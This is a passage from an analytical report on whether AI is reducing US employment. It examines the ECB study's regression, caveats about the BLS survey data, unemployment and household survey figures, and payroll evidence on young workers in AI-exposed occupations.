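| High-risk jobs | 35 | 33.6 | −1.4 |
| Medium-risk jobs | 42 | 43.1 | +1.1 |
| Low-risk jobs | 23 | 26.0 | +3.0 |
| Total | 100 | 102.7 | +2.7 |

By this calculation, total employment grew by nearly 3%, and low-risk jobs gained about twice as many workers as high-risk jobs lost. In an economy with 150 million jobs, that would mean about 2 million fewer high-risk jobs and 4.5 million more low-risk ones.

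The calculation treats the 4% and the 13% as changes in each group's total employment. But "on average" could also mean that every occupation counts equally, however few people work in it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) annual job count, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), lists 310 farm labour contractors and 4.3 million home health and personal care aides. If both count equally, the figures are averages of the percentage changes in each occupation, which may differ considerably from the change in a group's total employment.

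### Comparing jobs within the same industry

The two growth rates are just over 17 percentage points apart, but some of that gap may come from changes in the size of industries. If hospitals expand and newspapers shrink, occupations common in hospitals will grow faster even if no employer changes its mix of staff.

To remove this effect, Moder and Pommer used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much one group changed with how much another changed over the same period. They made a separate estimate for each year from 2020 to 2025, always measuring growth from 2019, and adjusted for each occupation's industry. They describe the calculation only in words, so this equation is a reconstruction:

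growth = α + β × risk + μ + ε

Growth is the percentage change in an occupation's employment in one industry since 2019, and risk is the occupation's risk group. The term μ differs by industry and captures whatever raised or lowered employment across that industry. The constant α is a common starting level, and ε is the part of growth the other terms don't explain. The result of interest is β, the change in growth associated with a higher risk group. All the terms except risk can differ from year to year.

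Moder and Pommer then rescaled β to show the difference between the high-risk and low-risk groups. If they numbered the groups 1, 2 and 3, they would have doubled β, so a gap of 15 points would mean a β of −7.5. This numbering assumes that going from low to medium risk makes as much difference as going from medium to high. Based on the job counts above, the steps appear to be about 10 and 7 points, so the assumption seems tolerable.

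The next table shows what the industry term does. The numbers are invented, with 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk jobs spread over two industries.

| | Low-risk jobs | High-risk jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing industry | 70 jobs, +14% | 30 jobs, −1% | 15 points |
| Shrinking industry | 30 jobs, +9% | 70 jobs, −6% | 15 points |
| Both together | 100 jobs, +12.5% | 100 jobs, −4.5% | 17 points |

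Within each industry, the gap is 15 points. Combining the industries widens it to 17 points, because most of the low-risk jobs are in the industry that is growing. A regression with industry terms gives the 15-point gap again.

The actual gap is just over 17 points in the raw data and about 15 in the regression, so the growth and decline of whole industries seems to explain little of it. Most of the gap arose within industries, where high-risk occupations came to make up a smaller share of workers.

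Part of the difference between 17 and 15 may also arise because Moder and Pommer "winsorised" the data, which means they replaced the highest and lowest 1% of growth rates with less extreme values. This prevents a tiny occupation that happened to triple in size from distorting the result.

Adjusting for industry makes the regression compare jobs mainly with others in the same industry. It compares high school teachers, who nearly all work in schools, mainly with other school staff, such as secretaries. It compares electricians largely with other employees of building contractors, including office clerks. Much of the 15 points may therefore come from the decline of clerical work.

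The adjustment can also remove too little or too much. Moder and Pommer used three-digit codes from the official industry classification, some of which are very broad. A single code covers law firms, advertising agencies and software consultancies. If software consultancies alone had a bad year, the industry term would absorb only part of it, and the rest could look like an effect of AI risk. But if AI took business away from an entire industry, the industry term would absorb that loss and hide a real effect.

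Moder and Pommer's chart of the yearly estimates includes a 95% confidence interval, a range that indicates statistical uncertainty, but they don't explain how they calculated it. Accountants, for example, work in dozens of industries. If accounting declines in all of them for the same reason, those dozens of observations are closer to one independent observation. Treating them as independent of each other would make the interval too narrow.

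### Why the gap does not count lost jobs

The earlier example of two equal groups showed that a 15-point gap can open whether total employment falls, holds steady or rises. Each worker who moves from the high-risk group to the low-risk group widens the gap twice, by shrinking the first group and enlarging the second. With 100 workers in each group, 7.5 such moves open the same gap as the loss of 15 high-risk jobs, but everyone stays in work.

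The real groups differ in size, with 35 high-risk and 23 low-risk jobs in every 100. At those sizes, any of the following changes would produce a gap of 15 points.

| Change per 100 jobs | Effect on total | In an economy with 150 million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 jobs move from high-risk to low-risk | None | No change |
| 5.3 high-risk jobs vanish | −5.3% | 7.9 million fewer jobs |
| 3.5 extra low-risk jobs appear | +3.5% | 5.2 million more jobs |

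The regression can't distinguish between these cases. It would also miss any effect AI had on both groups equally. If AI had eliminated 5% of the jobs in each group in every industry, α and the industry terms would absorb the loss and β would stay the same.

Low-risk jobs can't show what would have happened to high-risk jobs without AI, because AI may affect low-risk jobs too. Some people who leave high-risk jobs take low-risk ones, and customers who save money on cheaper services spend some of it on the work of electricians and teachers.

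### The survey behind the figures

Moder and Pommer name their source only as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). They almost certainly used its Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers. Their method requires yearly job counts by occupation within three-digit industries, and their separate wage analysis requires median hourly pay by occupation. *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, a chapter of the BLS methods handbook, lists both among the survey's published figures. The May 2025 estimates came out on 15 May 2026, five weeks before the ECB study. This identification of the source is an inference, and the problems described below apply only if it is right.

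The survey is large enough to support a comparison of hundreds of occupations within individual industries, which few other sources could do. According to BLS, the 2025 estimates draw on a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces, and about two thirds of those it contacted responded.

However, BLS designed the survey to describe employment at one point in time. The agency states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it "does not encourage" using the data to study changes over time. California's EDD, the state agency that publishes local figures, repeats the warning in *OEWS Wages*. Researchers compare years anyway because no other source offers the same detail, but they have to deal with several breaks in the data.

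### Three years of answers in every estimate

BLS surveys a new panel of workplaces every May and November and combines six panels to produce each year's estimates, so the May 2025 estimates include answers going back to November 2022.

The agency updates the total number of jobs in each industry from unemployment insurance records. It has no such records for how an industry's jobs divide among occupations, so it estimates that by combining three years of answers. Moder and Pommer compare occupations within industries, so they depend on the part of the data that is out of date.

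The blend gives more weight to recent answers. *Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program* (Dey, Piccone and Miller, 2019) tested the method that BLS has used since 2021 on data for May 2016. The newest panel accounted for 29% of estimated employment and the oldest for 7%. If the weights have stayed about the same, they show how slowly the data come to reflect an event. The table compares ChatGPT's release, on 30 November 2022, with the Federal Reserve's first interest rate rise of that year, in March.

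| Estimates for | Weight of answers from after the rate rise | Weight of answers from after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 29% | 0% |
| May 2023 | 71% | 29% |
| May 2024 | 93% | 71% |
| May 2025 | 100% | 93% |

If higher interest rates had caused employers to cut high-risk jobs all at once in March 2022, and AI had had no effect, less than a third of the change would appear in the May 2022 estimates. The gap would grow most a year later, in the first estimates after ChatGPT's release. A chart would therefore show the gap widening faster after the release, even though the cuts came eight months before it.

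Pooling also spreads the pandemic's effects over several years of estimates. BLS's *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* explains that five of the six panels behind the May 2020 estimates predate the pandemic, so these estimates show only part of its impact. Responses from November 2020 remain in the data through the May 2023 estimates. If waiters and hotel staff returned to work in 2021, the change in their industries' staffing would appear gradually over the following years. Fewer employers also responded during the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 and 2021 estimates less reliable.

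These problems affect the comparison of 2019 with 2025 less, because the two years share no panels and the pandemic answers had dropped out by 2025. The 15-point gap is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how it grew over time.

### New codes and a new method

BLS changed its list of occupations during this period. The estimates for May 2019 and May 2020 mix answers coded under the old list with answers coded under the new one, and the May 2021 estimates are the first to use only the new list. BLS temporarily merged some occupations so that it could combine the two sets of answers. For example, software developers shared a category with software testers, and data scientists had no separate figure before 2021.

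Anyone comparing 2019 with 2025 must either merge the later occupations in the same way or leave them out. Leaving them out could matter a great deal, because project management specialists, whom BLS had merged with other business specialists in 2019, held nearly 1.1 million jobs in 2025. Moder and Pommer don't explain how they matched the codes.

Careful matching can't remove every break in the data. Under the old occupation list, project managers could be in any of three categories, including "managers, all other" and "computer occupations, all other". As responses based on that list dropped out of the sample, project managers disappeared from those two categories. This reclassification shrank both categories without any job losses. Such changes could have widened or narrowed the ECB's gap, depending on the risk groups of the occupations involved. BLS also adopted new industry codes with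 the May 2022 estimates, so some three-digit industries no longer match those of 2019.

BLS changed its estimation method in May 2021. Before that, it weighted the workplaces that responded so that they represented the rest. It now predicts the staff of each workplace without usable answers, usually from the ten most similar workplaces that responded. Dey and colleagues applied both methods to the same 2016 data. For half of the 818 occupations they compared nationally, the new estimate was between 4.8% below and 2.5% above the old one. For one occupation in ten, it was more than 15% lower or more than 11% higher.

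The differences were much larger for occupations within detailed industries, where one estimate in ten was more than 42% lower or more than 61% higher. Moder and Pommer used broader industries, so the differences in their data are probably smaller. But a change of method could still look like a large gain or loss of jobs in a single occupation.

Dey and colleagues found no systematic difference in employment between the methods, so the errors should largely cancel out across hundreds of occupations unless they are related to AI risk. The three researchers had no reason to test for that relationship in 2019.

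Researchers can avoid this break by using BLS's *OEWS MB3 Estimates*, which recalculates the figures for May 2015 to May 2020 with the new method. Moder and Pommer don't say whether they used them for 2019. If they used the original figures, the comparison also covers slightly more than six years. The old method gave the six panels about equal weight, so the answers about staffing in the 2019 estimates date from early 2018 on average, while those in the 2025 estimates date from mid-2024. If the gap was growing steadily, the extra five months would add about one point to it.

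### Workers the survey leaves out

OEWS covers only employees, so it excludes the self-employed and the owners of unincorporated firms. It also excludes people who work for private households and most of farming.

This could bias the result in either direction. If a company dismisses a graphic designer and then hires her as a freelancer, the survey records the loss of a high-risk job. If an electrician gives up his own business to join a contractor, the survey records a new low-risk job. These changes would widen the gap, although both people still do the same work.

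But AI may also have taken work from freelancers first, since a client can stop using them without dismissing anyone. Moder and Pommer cite Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in highly affected occupations on a large online platform lost work and earnings. The 15 points do not include such losses.

### Did AI cause the gap?

In their abstract, Moder and Pommer write that their analysis "confirms that AI has widened the gap" in employment growth. This would follow if high-risk and low-risk jobs in the same industry would have grown at the same rate without AI. Economists usually test such an assumption by checking whether the two groups grew in parallel before the technology arrived. Parallel growth would make the assumption more plausible, but the ECB study shows no data from before 2019.

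The omission matters because the high-risk group probably includes many clerical jobs that were already in decline. If high-risk jobs had been growing 1.5 points a year more slowly than low-risk jobs before 2019, six more years of the same trend would produce 9 of the 15 points without any new effect of AI. The recalculated BLS figures begin in 2015, so Moder and Pommer could have checked for such a trend in the four years before 2019.

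*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) used OEWS data to test earlier years, though for pay instead of employment, and found that wages had already grown more slowly in AI-exposed occupations between 2015 and 2019. For employment, it found no significant link between exposure and growth from 2019 to 2023. This is weak evidence against the ECB result, because the comparison covers only 22 broad groups of occupations, ends two years before the ECB's and doesn't adjust for complementarity. But it suggests that the ECB result may depend on the risk index or on the years from 2023 to 2025.

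Moder and Pommer say they started in 2019 because it was the last year before the pandemic and they wanted to study recent developments. They add that AI had probably affected the labour market before then. If so, a gap before 2019 would not be evidence against AI as the cause. But there would also be no period without AI to compare with, and they would need another way to separate the effects of AI from those of ordinary office software.

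The same difficulty arises with the years just after 2019. The gap was already opening before ChatGPT came out, though Moder and Pommer's definition of AI goes beyond chatbots. Translation software could well have reduced the number of translators in 2021, but it is harder to see how it could have affected clerks, economists and graphic designers at the same time.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues considered this question in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), using monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025. They found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to language models began to rise in early 2022. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes computer code, became publicly available that June, but it can't explain a similar rise among office staff, engineers and lawyers. They knew of no other AI product from before ChatGPT that could have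 affected so many occupations, and concluded that the early rise probably had other causes.

Frank and colleagues suggest several explanations. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate increases in four decades in March 2022. Technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring boom, and job advertisements for software developers peaked early that year. A tax change also required firms to deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues don't claim to know which of these mattered most, but their statistical test points most to interest rates. Exposure to AI appears to have a large effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but the effect is no longer significant once they adjust for interest rates.

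This is a serious challenge to any study that dates the effects of AI from ChatGPT's release, though it doesn't refute the ECB's result. Frank and colleagues measured exposure differently, and they counted people claiming benefits. An employer who stops replacing clerks when they leave reduces employment without adding to those claims. High interest rates and the spread of AI also overlapped for much of the period, so their effects are difficult to separate using one episode.

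Moder and Pommer's best evidence for AI's role is that the gap widened faster after late 2022, when AI improved and spread rapidly. But the technology sector also began to contract in late 2022, as *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out, and because the samples are pooled, the effects of a shock from earlier that year would appear at about the same time.

The industry adjustment accounts for only some of these rival causes, such as restaurants closing in the pandemic. It can't remove the effect of changes that affect some occupations more than others within an industry, such as a company needing fewer receptionists once its staff work from home. Moder and Pommer cite research showing that exposure to AI is strongly correlated with remote work.

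The regression also doesn't control for AI adoption, as Moder and Pommer acknowledge in a footnote. An occupation counts as high-risk whether or not its employers use AI. If AI caused the gap, it should be wider where employers had adopted more AI, but they did not test this.

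## What unemployment figures and household surveys show

The ECB study counts jobs, so it can't show whether people who lost high-risk jobs became unemployed. Economists can look for this in the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate.

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to figures published on 4 December (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). That does not look like a country losing its jobs to AI, but employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000.

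### The unemployment rate since 2019

Unemployment averaged 3.7% in 2019. After the pandemic peak of 14.8%, it fell to 3.4% in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose slowly until late 2025. *November Employment Report* (Calculated Risk, 2025) recorded a rate of 4.6% for November 2025, since revised to 4.5%. From March to October 2026 the rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

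Unemployment rose by about one percentage point in the three years after ChatGPT came out, then fell by half a point in a year when AI was improving and spreading quickly. A return to the 2009 peak of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed people, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026.

This rules out mass unemployment so far, but it is much weaker evidence that AI has not eliminated any jobs, because the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding work.

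### Fewer unemployed people, but no more people in work

The 4.0% and the 6,000 come from different surveys. The payroll survey collects payroll counts from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, so it counts someone with two jobs twice and leaves out the self-employed. The household survey counts each person once.

In November, both surveys showed almost no change in employment. The payroll figure has a margin of error of about 122,000, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 128,000 jobs to a gain of 116,000. In the household survey, the number of unemployed people fell by roughly 170,000, but the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate fell for what economists call the wrong reason, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*,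 since the labour force shrank and employment did not rise.

The same thing happened over the whole year. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million. Combining this with the other published figures gives these approximate totals.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | 171.5 million | 170.5 million | −1.0 million |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million | −0.9 million |
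| Employed | 163.7 million | 163.6 million | −0.1 million |

Unemployment fell by nearly a million people while employment hardly changed, so the labour force shrank. Part of that decline may be a statistical revision, because the Bureau updates its population estimates every January.

Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank quoted by Carbonaro, attributes the slow growth in the supply of workers to ageing and immigration. When many people retire and few arrive from abroad, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Between June and October 2026 the population aged 16 and over grew by about 129,000 a month. If these people joined the labour force at the October average rate of 61.9%, employment would have to grow by about 77,000 a month to keep the unemployment rate at 4.1%. If retirements also lowered the share of adults in the labour force by a quarter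 of a percentage point a year, the economy would need only about 22,000 new jobs a month.

Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November. Dean Baker, an economist quoted by Xinhua, says that by most estimates this is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero.

Retirement can also conceal the effects of AI. In a workforce with 95 people employed and 5 looking for work, the unemployment rate is 5%. If three workers retire, and their employers use AI to do the work of two of them and hire one unemployed person to replace the third, employment falls to 93 and the number of people looking for work falls to 4. The unemployment rate falls to 4.1%, even though AI has eliminated two jobs.

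Economists disagree about whether the country is short of workers or short of jobs. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, quoted by Rainey, called the November report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs. If workers were that scarce, employers should be bidding up pay, but average hourly pay rose only 3.0% over the year, less than prices.

### Checking the people outside the labour force

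Two other measures help show what the unemployment rate leaves out. The participation rate is the share of the population aged 16 and over that is in the labour force. The employment-to-population ratio is the share of that same population in work, so it falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they look for new ones.

| | 2019 average | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 4.1% |
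| Participation rate | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 60.8% | 59.3% |

The unemployment rate rose by only 0.4 points, but about 4 million more Americans would have been in work in October 2026 if the employment ratio had stayed at its 2019 level. Ageing probably explains most of this shortfall. The baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, turned 62 to 80 in 2026. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom have retired, the employment ratio was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2019.

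Participation has also not declined steadily. It rose from 61.4% in July 2026 to 61.9% in October, then slipped to 61.8% in November, so November's departures alone are weak evidence of a trend.

The household survey also asks people outside the labour force whether they want a job. In October 2026, 6.0 million did, about the same number as in June. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate from 4.1% to 7.4%. Many of them had reasons for not looking for work that were unrelated to the job market. Only 448,000 were "discouraged workers", who had looked in the past year but had stopped because they believed there were no jobs for them. Adding this group alone would raise the rate to 4.4%. If AI had driven millions of people to give up looking, there should be many more discouraged workers, unless most of those people retired or no longer wanted a job.

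### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

A stable national rate could still hide rising unemployment among the workers AI is most likely to replace. Moder and Pommer cite evidence from Massenkoff and McCrory, who compared unemployment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI.

Both work for Anthropic, which sells AI to employers and has a commercial interest in what the public believes about AI and jobs. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company better. Its head, Dario Amodei, is among the most vocal in warning of economic disruption, as Axios points out in *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). Other researchers can check the comparison because the exposure scores and the household survey are public.

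Massenkoff and McCrory calculate an occupation's "observed exposure" from its tasks. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A covered task gets full credit if Claude does it and half credit if Claude assists a person. The occupation's score is the average across all its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If workers spend half their time on tasks that Claude automates, a fifth on tasks it assists with and the rest on tasks that aren't covered, the score is 50% + 10% = 60%.

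Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

Massenkoff and McCrory matched these scores to people in the household survey, using the last job of anyone who was unemployed. They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest scores and the 30% who scored zero, before and after ChatGPT's release. Unemployment rose slightly more in the high-scoring group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

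They moved the cutoff for high exposure from the top half of workers to the top 5%, looked separately at people aged 22 to 25, and replaced the survey with records of unemployment insurance claims. None of these variations showed a clear effect.

The two groups are very different, which makes the comparison less convincing. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average before ChatGPT came out and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the workers with no exposure, who were more likely to have to work in person. If something else has since made it harder for cooks and bartenders to find work, that could hide a similar effect of AI on programmers.

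The test can also miss fairly large effects. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that it could detect a difference of about one percentage point. The most exposed quarter of the labour force is about 43 million people, so AI could have raised unemployment by up to about 430,000 people without the test clearly showing it. Their test would detect what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%.

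The shift in the ECB study may be too small to detect this way. In the earlier calculation, AI displaced three million workers over six years, but only about 140,000 of them were looking for work at any one time. Even if all 140,000 came from the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, that group's unemployment rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. If each displaced worker needed a year to find a job, the increase would be about 1.2 points, just large enough to detect.

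### Other comparisons give different answers

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reached a similar result using the original exposure scores by Felten and colleagues. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The similar increases look more like a general weakening of the labour market than an effect of AI.

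By contrast, a newer study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations, especially among young people. Unemployed people from these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but workers were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster.

The disagreement may arise because Kaymak's study is later or because it uses a different exposure measure and comparison group. The pattern resembles the earlier example in which unemployment rose only because people found jobs more slowly, but it doesn't establish that AI is responsible, since high interest rates could also have slowed hiring.

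Massenkoff and McCrory found a hint of the same problem among young people. Because the survey returns to the same households, they could count how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The share starting jobs in occupations with no exposure to AI remained stable at about 2% a month. The share starting jobs in the most exposed occupations fell, averaging 14% below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release. There was no such decline among workers over 25.

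The 14% figure is barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Young people who didn't enter these occupations may also have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or returned to education. But the result points in the same direction as Stanford's research using payroll records, which cover many more young workers.

### Has the mix of occupations changed faster than before?

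The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses the household survey to study the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, these shares should change unusually fast, even if those workers soon found other jobs.

The Lab measures this change with a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count as positive. Dividing by two avoids double-counting a worker who moves from one occupation to another. D is the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

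In the ECB study, the high-risk share of jobs fell by two percentage points, the low-risk share rose by two and the medium-risk share hardly changed, so D is ½ × (2 + 0 + 2), or 2%. D would be larger if it were calculated from hundreds of occupations instead of three groups, because it would also include shifts between occupations within each group.

The Lab's researchers compare how the mix of jobs has changed since ChatGPT's release with how it changed after 1984, when computers were spreading through workplaces, and after 1996, in the early years of the commercial internet. The first edition, published in October 2025, covered 33 months. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they described a mostly stable labour market, with no decline in the share of workers in the jobs at greatest risk. A later Brookings review reports that the mix was changing at about the same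 pace as in the two earlier periods and had not accelerated since ChatGPT came out.

The Lab reached much the same conclusion in the latest edition, from 14 October 2026. It found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival in the workplace. In a follow-up study, the Lab also adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and found a similar result, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

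This result can be consistent with the ECB study because the two measure different things. Moder and Pommer examine whether high-risk jobs grew more slowly than low-risk ones, while the dissimilarity index shows how much the whole mix of occupations changed, whichever ones gained or lost. Occupations are always growing and shrinking, and a shift of 2% over six years could easily fit within the usual pace. AI could also have caused some of the recent change while other causes weakened.

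The Lab's finding that the riskiest jobs have kept their share of workers is harder to reconcile with the ECB result. Different starting dates may partly explain the discrepancy. The ECB comparison begins in 2019 and includes the pandemic, while the Lab's begins in late 2022. Brookings found that the occupational mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, though less than in the 1910s or the 1940s and 1950s. The Lab also uses different exposure measures, which lack the ECB index's adjustment for complementarity, and its data include the self-employed.

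The similarity to the earlier periods is only modest reassurance about the future. Computers and the internet eventually changed a great many jobs, so AI's effects could still grow after a slow start.

### Graduates without an occupation

Comparisons of unemployment by occupation classify people by their last job, so people who have never had a job are in neither the exposed group nor the comparison group. In October 2026, 778,000 people, or 11% of the unemployed, were looking for their first job.

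Graduates who worked while studying can distort the comparison in another way. Suppose a computer science graduate used to wait tables and now can't find a programming job because employers are using AI instead. The survey classes her as an unemployed waitress, so she raises the unemployment rate for an occupation with little exposure to AI. This makes AI's effect on exposed occupations look smaller.

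One solution is to group people by education. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey to study recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for their first job. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or for young people without degrees.

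Fairlie and Wu also added people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. Including them raised the unemployment rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations people can do remotely, which suggests that researchers could mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

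An average for all graduates may hide losses in particular subjects. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, groups graduates by degree subject, which, unlike a last job, can show what kind of work they were preparing for. It reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. This need not conflict with the result for all graduates, which also includes new nurses and teachers. Graduates without a job may also not be looking for one, and so may not count as unemployed.

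### How large an effect could the survey miss?

When unemployment is around 6%, the margin of error for a monthly change in the national rate is about 0.3 percentage points, or 425,000 people. The Bureau uses a 90% confidence level, so about one estimate in ten will be off by more than that. November's fall from 4.1% to 4.0% was well within the margin.

Survey estimates are less precise for smaller groups. Other things being equal, a group one tenth the size has a margin of error about three times as wide, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people surveyed. The unemployment rate for adults over 25 who did not finish high school rose from 4.3% in September 2026 to 5.8% in October, while the rate for everyone over 25 rose from 3.3% to 3.4%. A change in AI's abilities is unlikely to explain such a jump in one month.

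Researchers can reduce these errors by combining many months of data, but Massenkoff and McCrory did this and still could not have detected a difference much smaller than one point. Combining months also makes it harder to see when a change began, as does the gap in October 2025, when a government shutdown prevented the Bureau from carrying out the survey. For a group as narrow as 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, a household survey may miss a decline in hiring that is clear in a large payroll company's records.

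## What payroll and hiring records show about young workers

Payroll companies hold monthly records on millions of employees, including their ages and job titles. ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people, gave three Stanford University economists access to some of its records with names removed.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread loss of jobs to AI in this data. But in June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as employment of people that age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

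The study first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision extends it by nearly a year. Its results are descriptive, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much of the decline AI caused. Other economists attribute much of it to remote work, interest rates or disrupted schooling.

### The payroll records

The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. Keeping the firms fixed avoids counting a new ADP client's existing employees as new hires. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed in those years, but including them gave similar results. A second sample, of firms with records since January 2018, covers more of the period before ChatGPT.

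The sample doesn't match the American economy very closely. It has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. It also has a larger share of people in exposed occupations than national surveys do. About 30% of the records lack a job title. Where possible, the team filled the gap with the same worker's title from another month.

To measure exposure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. An occupation's score depends on the share of its tasks that people could do in half the time or less with generative AI, based on ratings from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Brynjolfsson's team sorted occupations into five groups by score. Software developers and customer service representatives are among the most exposed, and the least exposed group includes manual labourers and cleaners. Unlike the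 ECB study's index, these scores are not adjusted for complementarity.

The choice of exposure scores doesn't seem to matter much. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% under five alternative measures, including the index by Felten and colleagues on which the ECB study's is based.

ADP helps fund the Stanford lab and may review its papers to protect confidential information. Other researchers can't inspect the individual records, though the lab publishes results by occupation every month.

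### A 19% shortfall

| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |

The 19% comes from the last two rows. For every 100 young workers they had in November 2022, the exposed occupations had 89 in June 2026 and the others had 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Growth in the less exposed jobs accounts for nearly half of the gap. As in the ECB study, anyone who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one widens the gap twice, by lowering the count in exposed jobs and raising it in the others.

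By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but these were adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%.

Across all ages, the most exposed group grew only two percentage points less than the whole sample. That difference looks small compared with the ECB study's 15-point gap, but the ECB study covers a longer period, uses a different index and compares the top of the ranking with the bottom.

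Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed groups, using the firms with records since 2018. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. The difference was 5 points among people aged 26 to 30, which could be due to chance, and there was none among those aged 35 to 40. This counts against explanations that should affect all ages. If demand for software had collapsed, for example, experienced developers should have lost jobs too.

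### Why total employment hardly changes

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. The next table is based on a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 in which they make up 8%. It puts 57% of them in the two most exposed groups of occupations, the same share as in the sample in November 2022. It then applies the growth rates above, with older workers' employment growing just enough for total employment to rise by 6%.

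| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed occupations | 456 | 406 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other occupations | 344 | 378 | +10% |
| Everyone else | 9,200 | 9,816 | +6.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,600 | +6% |

If the number of exposed young workers had kept pace with the others, there would be 502 of them instead of 406. The shortfall of 96 jobs is 19% of the 502, but less than 1% of all jobs. Without it, total employment would have grown by 7% instead of 6%, so the shortfall among young workers would be hard to notice from the total alone.

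The effect on unemployment would probably be even smaller, because some of the people who might have filled those 96 jobs are working in less exposed occupations and others have stayed in education. Even if all of them were looking for work, they would add only 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

### Fewer hires rather than more departures

An occupation can have fewer young workers because employers hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. In the ADP data, hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, departures fell by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If employers were dismissing juniors and giving their work to AI, departures should have fallen less in the highly exposed occupations. The employment gap opened because hiring fell further in those occupations,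 which agrees with the weaker survey evidence from Massenkoff and McCrory on young people starting new jobs.

But departures include resignations, so a large fall in resignations could hide a small rise in dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found some signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

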